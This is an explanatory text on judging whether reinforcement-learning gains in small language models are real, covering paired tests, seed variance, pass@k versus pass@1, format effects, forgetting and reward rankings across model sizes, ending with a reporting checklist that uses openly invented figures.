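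A model's score falls within two standard errors of its true accuracy about 95% of the time. At 30% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 points on a 30-question AIME test and 2 points on the 500 questions of MATH-500.

Suppose training raises a score from 30% to 34% on 500 questions. If we treat the two tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.05^2 + 2.12^2}$, or 2.9 points, so the gain is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time.

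### Paired tests

The two models' scores aren't independent, because both models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same hard ones. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the questions on which the models differ. Suppose the trained model solves 50 questions that the starting policy failed, and fails 30 that it had solved. The gain is still 20 questions, or 4 points. If training had no real effect, each of these 80 changes was equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time. With 110 questions gained and 90 lost, the gain would also be 4 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

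Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, used McNemar's test on a 4-billion-parameter model that clicks and types on web pages. After SFT, the model succeeded in 27 of 55 episodes. They then tried 18 GRPO runs with different settings, and the best two configurations succeeded in 29 episodes, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. The p-values were 0.50 and above. Even a run that gained two episodes and lost none would have a p-value of 0.5.

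### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

A seed fixes the random choices a program makes. Changing the evaluation seed makes the same model write different answers, which shows how much its score depends on sampling. Changing the training seed produces a different model, because the prompts come in a different order and the rollouts differ. Ten evaluations of one checkpoint measure that checkpoint more precisely, but they don't show that the training recipe would work again.

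In Gan and colleagues' study, one configuration appeared to beat the starting policy with a p-value of 0.001 when evaluated with 25 more seeds. But all the episodes came from the same 11 tasks, and the result was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for that. Six training seeds then averaged 49.7%, compared with 49.1% before training, so Gan and colleagues attributed the apparent gain to a lucky training seed.

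*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that MATH-500 scores across five seeds of ordinary GRPO had a standard deviation of 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. With a standard deviation of 1.9 points, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 2.7 points about one time in three. A 2-point lead based on one run of each recipe is therefore weak evidence, however many questions the test has.

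Scores can vary much more between training runs when models act over several turns. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), three GRPO runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 72% on one test, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best run scored 80%, but the paper sensibly reports the mean.

Using the same seeds for both methods can remove much of this noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant, VEPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same three training seeds for both. The two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.8. The three paired differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. Three seeds give a rough estimate of spread, but such consistent differences are better evidence than a single larger difference.

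### Which gains survived a standard evaluation

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied the noise in maths evaluations and then retested published models. To measure the noise, they evaluated nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 seeds each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 questions. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for tests this small.

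Running more seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing on few questions, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between evaluation runs. The formula above gives a standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. Variances add, so if sampling the answers contributes 4.8 points, the choice of questions contributes about 6.7. Averaging ten runs cuts the sampling error to 1.5 points but leaves the error from the choice of questions unchanged, for a total of 6.9. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels part of this error, but only a second test can show whether the gain extends to new questions.

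The set-up also affects the score:

- Temperature changed scores by up to 15 points. Top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, changed them by up to 8.
- The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Some of that is probably chance, since five averages of ten runs could easily span 4 points.
- One 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.2% with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another. These were averages of only three runs, and a second model scored 26.6% with both packages.

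Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested the published models with one software package, choosing the best sampling settings for each. They averaged ten evaluation runs on the AIME tests and three on MATH-500. The table shows a selection.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.9% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| with Open-RS1 training | 85.1% | 28.9% | 21.3% |
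| with FastCuRL training | 87.9% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| with DeepScaleR training | 87.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base | 51.7% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| with Oat-Zero training | 73.5% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen's own instruct version | 74.7% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 64.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| with SimpleRL-Zoo training | 77.9% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| with Open-Reasoner-Zero training | 83.9% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
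| Qwen's own instruct version | 77.1% | 12.3% | 7.3% |

Most of the reported gains disappeared for the distilled model, which had already learned to reason from a larger one. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They call DeepScaleR's gain the only robust one. However, FastCuRL did almost as well, and the two differ by one question on AIME 2025.

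The gains from base models were much larger, and many were clearly significant. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model gained 22 points and the general 7-billion model gained 13 to 19. Qwen's instruct versions usually scored as high as these trained models or higher, though Open-Reasoner-Zero was the clear exception. That comparison helps someone choosing a model, but it doesn't test the reward, because the instruct versions also had different training data.

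Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated released checkpoints, so their ten seeds are all evaluation seeds. The study can't show how often rerunning each training recipe would produce an equally good model.

### Counting improvements from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Ghosh and colleagues varied the training seed, but used only two seeds per setting. They trained models with 1.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, none of them a plain base model, using two group sizes for each task.

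After training on GSM8K, performance improved in 58 of 72 comparisons across three models, two group sizes, six maths benchmarks and two measures (pass@1 and pass@5). Including two harder benchmarks that were reported but not counted gives 73 of 96, a similar share. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, performance improved in only 28 of 72 comparisons on other reasoning benchmarks. After training on code, it improved in 17 of 36.

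Counting improvements ignores their size. The 4-billion-parameter model's rise in pass@5 on MATH-500, from 31.4% to 31.5%, counts as much as its rise on GSM-Plus, from 9.1% to 20.3%. The comparisons also overlap, because both group sizes share a starting score and both measures use the same problems. Treating the 72 as independent coin tosses would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

Two seeds are also too few to measure the noise well. The 20.3% on GSM-Plus is the average of one run at about 16% and another at about 24%. Both runs beat the starting score, which is fairly convincing evidence of a gain, but the size of that gain is uncertain.

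In science, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model improved in 16 of its 24 comparisons, while the two larger models together improved in only 12 of 48. Training on one kind of question doesn't reliably help with others, even when the subject is similar.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

Training can raise pass@1, the average success rate of a single answer, while lowering pass@k for larger k.

On a hypothetical ten-problem test, the starting policy solves each problem 20% of the time. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

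| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| After training | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With one answer, the trained model is far better. With five or more, the starting policy solves more problems.

To measure pass@k, the tester samples $n$ answers per problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones. The chance that a random choice of $k$ of these answers includes a correct one is

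$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 16, this gives a pass@4 of 45%. Averaging over problems gives an unbiased estimate, and the same answers can be used to estimate pass@k for every smaller k.

Pass@k is a poor measure on multiple-choice tests because guessing earns a lot of credit. Random guessing among five options gives a pass@5 of 67%. After science training with groups of four, Ghosh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model kept its pass@1 of about 31% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but its pass@5 fell from 60.7% to 55.2%. The drop may only mean that the model had started to guess more consistently.

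### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, it has probably made existing abilities more reliable. If the trained model can solve problems that the starting policy couldn't solve in hundreds of attempts, training has, for practical purposes, added a new ability. Researchers disagree about which of these effects reinforcement learning has.

The results on small models are mixed. Training lowered pass@10 for all five of Aphale and Liu's 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent drop. For DeepScaleR, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that improved most clearly, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose by 9.0 points, pass@5 by 0.6 and pass@10 by 0.2. On AIME 2025, the gains were 4.4, 3.6 and 2.2 points. On both tests, the gains shrink as k grows, as expected if training mainly improved reliability, but ten attempts are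 too few to find the limit of what the starting policy could do.

Gan and colleagues' web agent also fits the reliability account. GRPO didn't help on tasks where the agent did best by always choosing its most probable action, but the same recipe raised its success rate by up to 22 points on tasks where random sampling worked better. The agent could already do these tasks some of the time, and training made its usual behaviour match its better attempts.

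The best small-model case for a new ability is Tattersall's multiplication experiment, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 69% on five-digit problems. Even there, the starting score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, about one in five groups of eight answers would contain a correct one to reinforce.

The main evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities comes from larger models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics, code and image questions. The trained models did better when allowed one answer per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of answers allowed, k, reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows the results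 for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 held-out competition problems.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 150, pass@1 had more than doubled, while pass@256 had hardly changed. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when pass@1 was rising slowly. The final drop of 5.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two tests as independent, so it is probably real. But it comes from one training run, and stopping early would have avoided most of it.

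Part of the pass@1 gain probably comes from fixing the format of the model's answers. Yue and colleagues prompted this base model without worked examples and measured 34.5% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Format problems affect pass@256 less, because a model with 256 attempts will usually get the format right at least once.

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model hadn't, but failed four that it had. Either model might solve some of the problems it missed if given more attempts.

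*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The paper reports gains from training at every k when the reasoning must be correct as well as the answer.

This objection has some force in mathematics, but it doesn't fully answer Yue and colleagues. They had read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

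*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the diagnosis for standard training, in which the model learns nothing from problems at the limit of its ability, but argues that a curriculum, a structured path to harder problems, can move that limit. Tattersall's experiment is consistent with this, since the model trained on shorter multiplications alongside the five-digit ones.

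Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises its success rate to 50%, the user has gained an ability, even though the model could always have produced a correct answer. For small models trained with ordinary GRPO on a fixed set of prompts, the evidence suggests that training mainly improves reliability. It doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can go further when easier problems lead up to harder ones.

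### Low starting scores and format repairs

Small models often start with low scores, which makes relative gains look large. Ghosh and colleagues report a 123.7% gain for their 7-billion-parameter model on Codeforces problems. The score rose from 0.76% to 1.70%, or by about two problems out of 198. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on GSM-Plus also rose by 123%, from 9.1% to 20.3%, but that is a gain of 11 percentage points on 2,400 questions.

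A low score may also mean that the set-up is unreliable. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, SimpleRL-Zoo training raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.3% to 12.0%, while the instruct version scored 57.5%. The trained model's score had a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three evaluation runs. At that accuracy, sampling different answers to 500 questions should produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 points, so something else, perhaps the prompt or answer extraction, was probably affecting the score.

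Format makes up a larger share of what the smallest models learn. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) used the same reward to train four models to answer questions from retrieved documents. The table shows three parts of the reward after 312 steps.

| Model size | Format | Answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.97 | 0.07 | 2.40 |
| 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.51 | 2.84 |
| 3B | 0.93 | 0.62 | 3.18 |
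| 7B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 3.67 |

The smallest model earned 65% of the largest model's total reward but only 9% of its answer reward. Its training curve could therefore look healthy even though it hardly ever answered correctly.

### Losing other abilities

Training can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover. The available comparisons don't show a simple effect of size on this damage, though small models might be expected to forget more because they have less spare capacity. In Ghosh and colleagues' science experiments, the smallest model improved most often and stayed much closer to its starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than the two larger models. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found no clear tendency for larger models to carry their gains over to new subjects better than smaller ones, and in several cases they did so less well.

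How far training moves the model may matter more. Gan and colleagues varied the learning rate on the 4-billion-parameter web agent. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, its success rate was 52.7%, not significantly different from the 49.1% before training. At 1 × 10⁻⁵ it fell to 33.3%, and at 2 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. The 8-billion version also got worse at higher learning rates.

Limiting which weights can change offers some protection. After training on code, Ghosh and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model fell from 8.8% to 6.3% on APPS. When they attached LoRA adapters only to the first and last two layers, it scored 10.1%. After science training, the same restriction recovered only about half of the loss on the science and engineering test mentioned earlier, so the model still scored slightly lower than it had before training. Detecting such a loss requires testing untrained abilities before and after training.

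### Whether the best reward stays best at larger sizes

The few direct tests suggest that the ranking of rewards can change with model size. Comparing rewards on a small model takes less compute, but the winner may not be the best choice for a larger model.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to shorten reasoning. One changes the KL penalty token by token. The other, reward shaping, gives extra credit to tokens the model is confident about in correct answers and penalises the rest when an answer is too long. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

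| Qwen model | Before training | Changed KL penalty | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.7% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| 4B | 62.4% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| 8B | 61.9% | 62.7% | 68.3% |

Someone who tested only the smallest model would have rejected reward shaping, which was the better method at 8 billion parameters. The result for the larger model is fairly solid, since reward shaping led on all four benchmarks, with a 5.6-point lead on MATH-500. The result for the smallest model is weaker, because two fifths of the gap comes from AIME, where the two versions differ by three problems.

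A reward's advantage may grow or shrink with model size even if the ranking of rewards stays the same. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reward for individual reasoning steps with a binary reward. Between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the stepwise reward's lead grew from 1.2 to 2.7 points on text but shrank from 4.8 to 1.8 points on image questions. Two sizes don't establish a scaling law, as the paper notes.

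How hard the problems are for the model may explain some of these changes. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming rewards that ranged from loose, testing programs only on small inputs, to strict, adding larger inputs on which slow programs fail. On problems near the model's limit, stricter rewards led to fewer slow programs but more wrong ones, so the share of problems solved hardly changed. The smaller model already showed this trade-off on medium-difficulty problems, but the larger one showed it only on hard problems.

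A comparison across sizes should therefore use the same test and match the problems to each model's starting success rate. Before a large run, it's worth trying the best two rewards at one intermediate size, with several seeds each.

### What to report

All the figures in this example are invented. The gain passes a paired test and repeats across seeds, but nearly all of it comes from making answers readable.

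| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scores in points, with the number of questions | 30.0% to 34.0% on 500 questions |
| Questions gained and lost | 50 gained, 30 lost (p = 0.03) |
| Evaluation settings | Same template, temperature and token limit; one answer per question |
| The gain from every training seed | 4.0, 2.6 and 4.8 points |
| Readable answers, and accuracy among them | 88% readable, 34.1% correct before; 99% readable, 34.3% correct after |
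| Pass@k from a separate sample | Pass@16: 62% before, 61% after |
| An ability the reward didn't cover | Science test: 48.5% before, 47.0% after |
| Other model sizes tested | None, so the ranking of rewards applies only to this size |
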